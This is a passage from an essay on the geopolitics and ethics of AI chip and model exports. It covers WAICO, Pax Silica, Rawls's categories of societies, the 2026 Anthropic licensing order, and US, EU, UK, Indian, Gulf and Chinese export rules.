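In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI, as Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance* reports. On 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, as an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

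Xi Jinping opened a conference in Shanghai the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that he objected to the "overstretching" of national security concerns and said that AI should not be a "solo performance by any single country". Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, as telling the same audience that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

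Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed later, at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* counts 38 founding members and reports that China was the first to ratify the agreement. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no G7 or EU country was among the original 29. In November, before a summit in Shenzhen, China's ambassador in Washington urged the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

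RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, gives the organisation's aims as wider access to AI and safe, ethical systems. Its main functions are harmonising technical standards, making systems compatible and supporting open-source software. Neither list includes a duty to supply members with chips or leading models. Xi separately offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). The organisation therefore gives members equal standing but leaves the supply of chips and models to whatever China and the other members choose to offer.

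The United States has its own group, Pax Silica. On 15 November 2026, the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain signed a declaration on protecting the infrastructure and supply chains behind advanced AI, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

Beijing's complaint about "ideological lines" fits this group badly. Qatar and the UAE are hereditary monarchies, and V-Dem classes India and Singapore as electoral autocracies. Brazil, which V-Dem scores higher than the United States on its liberal index, signed up in Shanghai. The membership list looks much more like the alignment test than like any division between democracies and autocracies in Washington's speeches. Beijing's other complaint, about exclusive groups, does fit, but it is weaker because every alliance excludes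 somebody, and a state outside one can still buy a great deal from its members.

### Who pays when a supplier refuses

A supplier aims its refusal at a government, but the government's subjects bear much of the harm. People in an autocracy didn't choose their rulers and can't vote out the policy that provoked the refusal. If a foreign official then refuses to supply their hospitals because they have no vote, they are denied AI as well as a say in their government.

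In 1986 the UN General Assembly declared that every person and all peoples have a right to take part in, contribute to and enjoy development. The vote was 146 to 1, with eight abstentions, and the United States cast the only vote against. On 1 July 2024 the Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-drafted resolution on building AI capacity, sponsored by more than 140 countries, including the United States. The sponsors want to close the gap in AI between rich and poor countries through training, technical help and cooperation, and they call for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment.

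Chinese diplomats can read that last phrase as a condemnation of chip controls. American officials, who had been restricting chips to China since 2022, evidently didn't, or they wouldn't have sponsored the text. General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind anyone, so no court will settle the question. The consensus suggests that nearly all governments accept the aim of sharing AI's benefits, but it is poor evidence that they accept a duty to sell any particular thing.

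Developing countries mostly ask for concrete things. In Havana in 2023, the Group of 77, their largest bloc at the UN, rejected technological monopolies that hold back poorer countries. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that the global South most lacked computing power, talent, data and money. India has since signed the Pax Silica declaration. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership in setting up the Shanghai-based WAICO, according to Xinhua, and Kazakhstan has joined it. Both countries probably care more about getting the technology than about which great power's doctrine comes with it.

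The development argument is strongest for basic services, which need few chips. The American threshold for data centres serving companies from restricted countries is roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip produced 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, together they would produce about 65 billion a day, enough for 13 million medical consultations of 5,000 tokens each. Hospitals have busy hours and need spare capacity, so the true figure would be lower, perhaps by a lot. Even so, a country requesting 100,000 chips would need to justify them by more than medical consultations.

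A country may well have a claim to the means to build its own AI. The 1986 UN Declaration on the Right to Development covers contributing to development as well as enjoying it, and a country that only rents foreign services can lose them overnight if the supplier changes its mind. A government might also reasonably want to train models in its own languages or keep its patients' records at home. These are reasons to supply chips in quantity, and they carry real weight for a country like Indonesia or Kenya. They carry less weight when the buyer's army would use the same chips to overtake the supplier.

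The harm from refusing to export AI falls on people who didn't choose their rulers, but so does the harm from exporting it. The same woman may need a better cancer scan and be someone the police want to follow. The right to development doesn't belong to rulers alone, since under the 1986 UN declaration states should also remove obstacles to development that result from violations of civil and political rights.

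So a supplier may want to sell with conditions. In *Economic Statecraft* (2018), Cécile Fabre defends some forms of sanctions and conditional aid as ways to promote human rights abroad, despite the harm they do to civilians and the interference in other states' affairs. A condition justified by human rights ought to serve the people whose rights are at stake. A rule that chips sold to hospitals must stay there clearly does this, but a demand that the buyer remove its Chinese telephone network serves the supplier. Most of Washington's conditions on chip sales, such as the cap on shipments to China and the duty to screen remote users, also serve the supplier. They may be justified as self-defence, but not as help for the buyer's population.

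Conditions also differ in what happens to a buyer who refuses them. If a supplier owes the buyer nothing, a conditional offer leaves the buyer no worse off than no offer. It is more like a threat when the supplier also stops everyone else from selling, or when the buyer's people already had a claim to what is being sold. Basic medical help is the best candidate for such a claim. A supplier that could provide it cheaply but withheld it until the government called elections would be holding patients hostage. For services like that, a supplier can defensibly set conditions only on how the buyer uses them.

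Countries that the United States might refuse can already get many of these services by using model weights published by Chinese companies. An American refusal to provide them would therefore do little harm or good. Refusing to sell large numbers of chips does hurt the buyer, because the United States and its allies are much harder to replace as suppliers.

### What Rawls would let a liberal state withhold

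In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the American philosopher John Rawls argued that liberal societies should fully tolerate some societies that aren't liberal. He meant that they should not use military, economic or diplomatic sanctions to make those societies change their ways, and should also treat them as equal members in good standing.

To earn toleration, Rawls argued, a people has to be "decent". It must have no aggressive aims, and its legal system must secure a short list of human rights, including life, freedom from slavery and forced labour, a measure of liberty of conscience, personal property and the equal treatment of similar cases. Its officials must sincerely believe that the law serves a common idea of justice, and they must consult the groups in society and answer dissent seriously. Free elections aren't required. Rawls's example was an imaginary country, Kazanistan, where only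 Muslims can hold high office but people of other religions can practise freely and the rulers listen to them.

He called a regime that refuses to comply with a reasonable law of peoples an "outlaw state". Such regimes may go to war to advance their own interests, or violate basic human rights at home. Burdened societies are not aggressive, but they are not well ordered either, because they lack the political traditions, skills or resources to run decent institutions. Other peoples have a duty to help them. A benevolent absolutism respects human rights but gives its people no meaningful role in political decisions.

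Rawls wrote nothing about AI. The table works out what his categories would imply for the three things a supplier might withhold.

| Society | Basic AI services | Chips in quantity | Systems that could dominate others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Trade on fair terms | Trade on fair terms | No claim to them |
| Decent, not liberal | The same terms as a liberal people | The same terms as a liberal people | No claim to them |
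| Benevolent absolutism | Trade | Trade, with checks on use | No claim to them |
| Burdened | Supply, as part of the duty to help | Supply as far as decent institutions need them | No claim to them |
| Outlaw state | Supply where they reach the people and not the regime | Refuse | Refuse, and keep a deterrent |

The main result is that the first two rows have the same entries. An official who sells 100,000 chips to a liberal democracy but refuses them to a decent monarchy, when the risk of leakage is the same, breaks Rawls's rule. Rawls also thought it unreasonable for a liberal government to pay other peoples to become more liberal. That counts against the entente strategy, in which Amodei hoped that autocracies would become liberal democracies partly to share in the benefits of AI. Rawls would allow this pressure on outlaw states, and would let well-ordered peoples deny them economic help,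 but on his view Kazanistan should get its share without having to become liberal.

Rawls's rules are strict on some of the states that most often appeal to non-interference. China's mass detention of Uyghurs violates rights on even his short list, so a tolerant liberal could refuse it chips without citing one-party rule. Russia's invasion of Ukraine fails his requirement of peaceful aims. He also criticised a democracy, the United States, for helping to overturn elected governments in Chile, Guatemala and Iran.

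No index measures decency in Rawls's sense. Freedom House marks down a country without competitive elections, whether or not its rulers consult anyone. An official following Rawls would have to look at a country's wars, its treatment of minorities and how its officials respond to petitions, and so would mostly be applying a conduct test.

Liberal critics think Rawls tolerates too much. Kok-Chor Tan, for example, objects that Rawls gives whole societies a respect that liberals owe to individuals. A liberal state can tolerate an illiberal church because members can leave and the police will protect them if they do, but a dissenter in Kazanistan may have no other country to go to.

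AI makes this worry more serious. If a decent government consults its people partly because it depends on them, imported chips may remove that reason to listen, and the sale will have helped to make the society one that Rawls would no longer call decent. Rawls judged societies as they stand, which works well enough for trade in wheat. But a supplier of chips in quantity who took his idea of decency seriously would also consider how the sale was likely to affect consultation. This justifies checks on use, which should apply equally to a democracy with weak courts, but it doesn't justify refusing to sell to every non-liberal state.

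### Whether talk of democracy and autocracy carries prejudice

Some scholars suspect that politicians who talk about democracy and autocracy are drawing on older ideas about West and East. *Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024) connects the rhetoric of a US-China AI arms race with the "clash of civilizations" and with anti-Chinese racism. The political scientist Samuel Huntington made the phrase "clash of civilizations" famous in the 1990s, when he predicted that future conflicts would follow cultural boundaries. "Yellow peril" was a late nineteenth-century slogan for the fear that East Asians would overwhelm the West.

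Some officials do talk this way. In 2019 Kiron Skinner, then head of policy planning at the State Department, described the contest with China as a fight with a really different civilisation, and said the United States had never before faced a great-power competitor that was "not Caucasian". Her remark overlooked Japan, which attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, and had nothing to do with how China's rulers come to power.

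The tests do not sort states by culture, which is evidence against prejudice in the tests themselves. Taiwan is largely Chinese in language and culture, and Freedom House ranks it among the freest places in Asia. Russia and Belarus face severe export controls, as the mostly European countries of the Soviet bloc did under CoCom. The Pax Silica signatories come from at least four of Huntington's civilisations.

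Prejudice can affect judgment earlier, when an official guesses at intentions. Nobody in Washington can see what the Chinese leadership plans to do with advanced AI, and an official who already thinks of the Chinese as inscrutable or bent on conquest will guess in line with that belief. She can check herself by asking whether she would draw the same conclusion from the same evidence about a European state. It also helps to name the party, the ministry or the company that did something, rather than "the Chinese".

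The label can also be applied to people who have left the country. Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residence. Releasing it to a Chinese student who came to America to get away from the Communist Party therefore counts as an export to China. The China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022, led to several failed prosecutions of academics. The department's head of national security said he had found no racial bias in the cases but accepted that the programme had fed a harmful perception of it, though the difference probably mattered little to the scientists who lost years to those cases.

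The other side also appeals to civilisation. In 2023 Xi launched the Global Civilization Initiative, calling on countries not to impose their own values and models on others. Singapore's former leader Lee Kuan Yew made a similar argument in the 1990s about Asian societies and Western democracy. Kim Dae-jung, a South Korean dissident who later became president, replied in 1994 that Asia had its own democratic traditions and that the real obstacle to democracy was the resistance of authoritarian rulers. A few years later Amartya Sen made a related argument, that Asia is too large and varied to have a single set of values. Taiwan and South Korea hold competitive elections, which is evidence against the view that elections are foreign to Asian cultures.

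### Systems that nobody has a claim to

Governments already accept one ban on transfers that ignores the recipient's values. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may not transfer nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", so the United States may not give them to an ally like Denmark or an adversary like North Korea. China joined the treaty in 1992, so it accepts that legally equal states can have very unequal access to the most dangerous technology. It also restricts exports of some of its own strategic goods, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in its 2025 plan, calls only for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology. Beijing and Washington both restrict sensitive technology but disagree about what is sensitive.

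A state with an AI able to cripple other countries would wrong nobody by keeping it from them. Giving it to everyone would increase the chances that somebody used it or lost control of it. The recipient's regime type hardly matters here, since an official who would refuse such a system even to a democracy like Portugal doesn't need a democracy index to justify refusing it to Belarus.

But sovereign equality gives other states a strong objection to anyone having such a system. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that one state dominates another if it can interfere at will, even if it never does. A kind American president who could switch off Indonesia's power stations would still dominate Indonesia, and Indonesians have no vote in American elections. Rawls thought that reliable states had to keep some nuclear weapons to deter outlaw states, and one could defend a democratic lead in AI the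 same way. That argument would justify enough power to deter an attack, but the "eternal 1991" that Amodei once hoped for goes well beyond that.

Those who want democracies to lead may answer that someone will build advanced AI first, and that a country with courts is the least bad candidate. They could be right and still owe other countries something. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without weapons accepted inspections and received in return a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the weapon states would work towards disarmament. The equivalent for AI would be generous access to basic services and to chips for civilian use, together with limits on the leading systems that other governments could verify. But more than fifty years after the treaty, the five weapon states still have their weapons, so a country asked to do without the most powerful AI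 would be sensible to insist on inspections of the leading systems before relying on a promise to limit them.

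## How access to advanced chips and models is decided in practice

Officials who write licensing rules have to turn arguments about elections, abuses and alliances into lists of countries, companies and products. The reasons they publish don't always match the lists, so the best way to find out which test a government applies is to look at how it classified each state. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, because it controls the best chips and has rewritten its rules almost every year since 2022.

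### From one target to three tiers

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of advanced chips, computers that contain them, and some equipment for making them (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). BIS later said the aim was to limit China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". In 2022 it also said that China used such technology to commit human-rights abuses, but this did not affect who could buy. A Chinese children's hospital needed the same licence as the Chinese police, while Saudi Arabia, a repressive state but not a military rival, could go on buying.

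The first rule set a limit on how fast chips could exchange data, and Nvidia responded by selling China versions with slower connections. A year later BIS replaced that limit with one on performance density, which compares a chip's computing power with its size. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop China from buying through intermediaries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). BIS took these countries from three existing groups, made up of countries under an American arms embargo and countries it already associated with national-security or missile-technology concerns. The 43 included the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

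In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to the whole world. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that exporters would have needed a licence to send anyone advanced chips or the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. An exception covered chips for 18 allies and partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS would have presumed approval for most other countries until each reached a cap, and denial for the most sensitive. A buyer could also have received up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP) a year (about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips) without a licence.

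The cap for a typical country in the middle tier was about 50,000 H100s through 2027. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the system to Allied rationing in the First World War, and lists India, Israel, Poland and the UAE among the countries in this tier. Portugal was also in it, although Freedom House gives Portugal 96 points out of 100 and the UAE, an absolute monarchy, 18. Ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier. The European Commission objected on the day the system was announced.

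All 18 favoured places were democracies, which is the best evidence that any American chip rule has used a regime-type test. But being a democracy was not enough, since many were left out. Alliance with the United States did not decide the list either, since Poland and Portugal, which belong to NATO, were left out of the top tier, while Ireland, which does not, was included. A White House fact sheet described the 18 as places with strong protection for technology and with technology industries aligned with American security interests. Rich democracies are more likely than other states to fit that description, so BIS could have drawn up the same list without considering regime type. Singapore, a rich electoral autocracy with a capable civil service, was in the middle tier, but this does not settle the question because Austria and Switzerland, both rich democracies, were there too.

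The fact sheet also said that agreements between governments would build an international ecosystem of "shared values", but neither these agreements nor the special certification offered to companies required a government to treat its citizens better. A country that signed an agreement could double its cap by aligning its export controls, energy policy and technology security with those of the United States. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed, a company in the middle tier that gained the certification could obtain more than six times the amount otherwise allowed to its entire country, but to qualify it had to reassess its business with arms-embargoed countries.

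Industry and allied governments protested against the rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, and Morrison Foerster cites those protests in explaining the decision. BIS said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". It promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" and keep it from adversaries.

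### Deals in place of tiers

BIS made that announcement on 13 May 2025, the day President Trump arrived in Riyadh. Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, he and the UAE's president unveiled plans for an AI campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, and the rest to American companies building data centres there. One year's imports would have been about ten times the Diffusion Rule's cap for the country through 2027.

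In return the UAE promised to align its security rules with American ones, including protections against diversion, and to invest in data centres in the United States. G42 had removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese holdings before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, if they met security and reporting requirements. The announced conditions concerned where the chips went and who could use them, and did not mention elections, courts or what the two countries' police might do with the computing power.

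Supporters of these deals could argue that the Gulf states would otherwise have bought from Huawei, and that American companies running the data centres could see more of what happened inside them. These arguments are reasonable on leakage and market share, but they leave the concerns behind a conduct test unresolved. Someone who wants democracies to lead because autocrats will use AI for repression should find the deals hard to accept.

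The American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, offers the same bargain more widely. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications for particular countries, and the government gives the ones it chooses financial and diplomatic support. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same month, offers American technology to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". The plan mentions American values only to say that the models it wants to export should be founded on them. A buyer has to accept the product and the alliance, but it can have any form of government.

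In December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the proceeds. An alignment test cannot explain selling to the main rival. Part of the explanation is that the H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Trump kept off the Chinese market. Another part is that Nvidia wanted the customers and Washington wanted the money. BIS put the decision into law in January 2026 with a rule that moved these sales to case-by-case review. Beijing discouraged the purchases, which did more to keep the chips out of China than American licensing policy did.

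### The order that covered every foreigner

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving foreigners access to its strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the letter as covering "any destination worldwide" and any "foreign person" wherever located. The order therefore applied to foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

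The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government appeared to have learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It complied but argued that officials should block a model only through a transparent process set out in statute. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes a report that officials also feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That report rested on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it.

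The letter cited as its legal basis a power to control emerging technologies and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds some factual support for concern about foreign intelligence services, because the models reportedly had offensive capabilities. But using those grounds to require a licence for every foreigner was unprecedented, and it put a hospital in Toronto under the same requirement as Russian military intelligence.

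Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that on 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The approved partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. A Canadian engineer could therefore use the model if she worked for an approved American power company but not if she worked for a Canadian one. According to Mayer Brown's lawyers, another developer limited the release of its new models to a small group of partners on the same day, at the government's request but without any licence requirement.

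Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement, which referred to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented. DW reports that Anthropic had committed to detecting and addressing security problems. The company's promises and the government's view of the models changed in those 18 days, but no country had to change its government or alliances for its citizens to regain access.

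The exemption for American organisations suggests that officials wanted to keep the models among users they could reach through American law, rather than keep them from everyone. If the models had been too dangerous for anyone to have, officials would have had a reason to disregard the recipient's values, as the nuclear treaty does. Such an order is also hard to target precisely. Reddie points out that the model stays on servers in the United States while people elsewhere use its capabilities, which makes it unclear what officials are licensing. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority.

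### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returned to general rules on 16 November 2026, with a control on computing power that companies rent abroad. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre in any country if the exporter knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in, or ultimately owned from, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA counts 22 embargoed countries, which BIS calls Country Group D:5, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

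That list is based on governments' past conduct. The United States stopped selling arms to China in 1989, after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square, and the embargo remains in place. Other countries are on the list because of wars, coups or terrorism. BIS now uses it to find companies that might help a rival's army, so a judgment about China's conduct in 1989 helps decide who may rent processors today. The list is a poor guide to regime type, since at least 70 of the 92 autocracies V-Dem counts are not on it.

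The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. It applies only to the computing power the centre supplies to these companies, so a large data centre with a small Chinese tenant stays below it. A Norwegian operator could rent 700 H100s to a Chinese company from one site. But if it rented out 400 at each of two sites that shared work over a network, the rule would add them together as "linked data centres", and the total of 800 would cross the threshold.

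BIS reviews applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days from then, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future restrictions. Their past deployments may also be a problem, because BIS now says that its previous rules already covered a data centre if a company from an embargoed country was its main remote user, with more than half of its computing power. BIS advises exporters who read the rules more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments significant but contestable.

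#### Five new countries and one awkward partner

Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence regardless of who the data centre's tenants are, because BIS considers the risk of diversion from these countries higher than normal. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), Chinese companies had been renting capacity in parts of Southeast Asia, where four of the five countries are. The reason for including Brazil is less clear, and BIS's summary of the rule gives no figures for any of the five. BIS may have been influenced by the very large data centre that TikTok's Chinese parent company had announced in the state of Ceará. Poor relations between the US and Brazil, which had spent much of 2025 in a dispute over tariffs, may also have been a factor.

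Washington accepted Singapore as a partner in Pax Silica, the group that pledged to protect the supply chains behind advanced AI, and then named it in the November rule as a place from which chips leak. The two decisions are consistent if Washington distinguishes between how friendly a government is and what goods pass through its country. Combining both in one alignment test hides this difference, and the November rule gave more weight to the movement of goods.

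Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) describes a large exception to the licence requirement for the five countries. An exporter needs no licence if the final recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports, the first of which was due on 1 December. Two data centres on the same street in Johor could therefore face different rules because one belongs to a Malaysian company and the other to an American one.

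The government can add countries to the five. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower export-control status for states that tolerate evasion. A state can respond to this kind of test without changing its constitution. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their graphics chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

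Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the UAE also faces a licence requirement, with an exception for transactions that involve only pre-approved entities. It also describes a problem for Israeli chip designers. Companies that design advanced chips usually pay a foundry, such as Taiwan's TSMC, to make them, and the foundry must presume that a chip falls under the controls unless it can show otherwise. "Authorized" designers have an easier route, but they must come from Taiwan or from one of two groups of countries that BIS favours, and Israel is in neither group. Israeli designers therefore need individual approval, although V-Dem classifies Israel as a democracy and the country is one of Washington's closest military partners.

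The rule also formally ended the Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers, data centre certification scheme and control on model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept an exception for companies that make advanced chips and computing equipment, and that certain foreign-made chips are still subject to American jurisdiction worldwide.

#### What Trump and Xi decided

The rule took effect the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Earlier that week, China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures unless the two sides reached a resolution, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that the meeting produced no new agreement on advanced technology. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that neither Trump's opening remarks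 nor China's account of the talks mentioned chips, although Trump spoke of possible later sales of Blackwell chips.

According to the Chinese account, the two sides would cooperate more on AI, and Xi said they should manage the disagreements they could not resolve at once. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two leaders were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

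Trump's willingness to discuss later chip sales suggests that Washington withholds chips because China is a rival, not because it is a one-party state. Xi can offer concessions on minerals, soybeans or tariffs in exchange for chips, but he would have nothing to offer if the objection were to one-party rule. Anyone who supports the controls because of how Beijing treats its people has reason to worry that a president may give up the controls for something unrelated.

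### How well each test predicts the American rules

The table compares V-Dem's classification of six of the states discussed earlier with the rules for shipping advanced chips to a local company in each. It leaves out the separate control on data centres with Chinese tenants, which applies everywhere.

| State | V-Dem class, end of 2025 | Rule of October 2023 | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Rule of November 2026 |
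|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Closed autocracy | Licence | Presumption of denial | Licence |
| UAE | Closed autocracy | Licence | Capped | Licence unless pre-approved |
| Singapore | Electoral autocracy | No licence | Capped | Licence |
| India | Electoral autocracy | No licence | Capped | No licence |
| Hungary | Electoral autocracy | No licence | Capped | No licence |
| Brazil | Electoral democracy | No licence | Capped | Licence |

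The prediction that autocracies would need a licence and democracies would not was right for three of the six countries in 2023 (China, the UAE and Brazil) and three in 2026 (China, the UAE and Singapore), which is no better than chance. This is only a rough check because there are so few countries, and using Freedom House's ratings would give a somewhat better result, because it rates Hungary and India Partly Free. Closed autocracies did need a licence in both years, but the American government has also been willing to sell the UAE more chips than almost any other country of its size could use.

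Diversion fits the list better, but the comparison overstates how well, because BIS both drew up the list and supplied the explanation. An independent check is whether known leaks predict which countries are listed. They do for Singapore and Malaysia, which had featured in reports of chips reaching China, but not for India. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian company had shipped high-end servers containing Nvidia chips to Russia, yet India is not among the five listed countries. India's usefulness against China probably counted for more than a leak to Russia.

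American ownership explains much of the rest. American companies would have received four-fifths of the chips in the reported UAE deal, American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, and American-owned data centres are exempt from the licence requirement in the five new countries. Officials can justify this preference as a check on leakage, since an American company has more to lose from breaking American law, but it also benefits American companies.

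A state's conduct matters least in the general chip rules. Saudi Arabia's interior ministry could rent a thousand H100s from an American data centre in Riyadh without triggering the November control, because the country is not under an arms embargo. BIS's 2020 human-rights policy could in principle count against a chip licence for the same ministry, but no major chip rule since then has listed a country because of its police's conduct.

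### Other governments

European law gives conduct a larger formal role. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation leaves licensing decisions to member states but requires them to consider factors including sanctions, the intended use, the risk of diversion, and the EU's criteria for arms sales, one of which is respect for human rights in the destination country. A general authorisation lets exporters send most listed goods to a short list of countries, including Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. All of them are both democracies and close partners, so it is unclear from the list which quality earned them a place. In September 2025 the European Commission added advanced computing chips to the common control list.

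The European decision that has mattered most for AI came in 2023, when the Netherlands began to require licences to export more of ASML's chipmaking machines to any destination outside the EU. Ministers said they wanted to prevent undesirable military uses, avoid unwanted strategic dependence and preserve Dutch technological leadership. The rule does not name China, but nearly everyone understood that it was aimed at China.

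As a buyer, the EU has accepted Washington's alignment test. In a joint statement in August 2025, it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones to avoid leakage to "destinations of concern". Washington would then try to make the exports easier. Nobody required Hungary to restore the independence of its courts first, since that has no bearing on an alignment test.

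The United Kingdom's licensing criteria also cover both conduct and leakage. Officials must refuse an export if they see a clear risk that it might be used for internal repression, and they must consider whether the buyer might pass it on. The National Security and Investment Act also lets ministers block takeovers of AI companies. The government has said that it will not judge a buyer on its country of origin alone but will consider any ties to a state hostile to Britain, so it assesses alignment company by company.

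India's published criteria for dual-use exports include the end user's credentials, the risk that goods will reach terrorists, and the recipient state's own export controls. They don't include whether the recipient is democratic, although Indian leaders often call India the world's largest democracy. India has good reasons to leave this out, since it buys weapons and oil from Russia, trades with the Gulf monarchies, and was itself capped under the Diffusion Rule despite being a democracy. The government also subsidises computing power for Indian companies and researchers, which makes India less dependent on meeting other governments' criteria.

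Gulf governments mostly receive technology, and they have accepted Washington's conditions without discussing values. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have offered money, cheap energy and a promise to keep their distance from Huawei. Both also want to rent computing power to others. A draft Saudi law of 2025 would let foreign governments and companies run data centres in the kingdom under their own countries' laws, if those countries sign an agreement with Saudi Arabia. Both democracies and autocracies could sign one.

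Under China's Export Control Law of 2020, officials are to consider national security, international obligations, and the item's sensitivity, destination, end user and end use. Like India's criteria, the list omits the buyer's form of government, which is consistent with Beijing's case for equal access. But the law also lets China retaliate against any country that abuses export controls to harm its interests, so a state's policy towards Beijing can count against it. China had suspended a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026.

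Beijing can also restrict exports of Chinese AI. Since 2020 its catalogue of restricted technologies has included some algorithms for personalised recommendations, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. In January 2026 its Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore, complied with Chinese export rules. Reports that Beijing may restrict exports of China's leading models are plausible, since officials could add models to the catalogue without a new law. Doing so would conflict with Xi's calls for AI to be shared, and would do little about models whose weights anyone can already download.

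China applies a values test within its borders. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". A foreign company's product must meet that test, whatever government the company comes from. The American plan to export models founded on American values applies a similar test to products sold abroad.

### Companies' own rules

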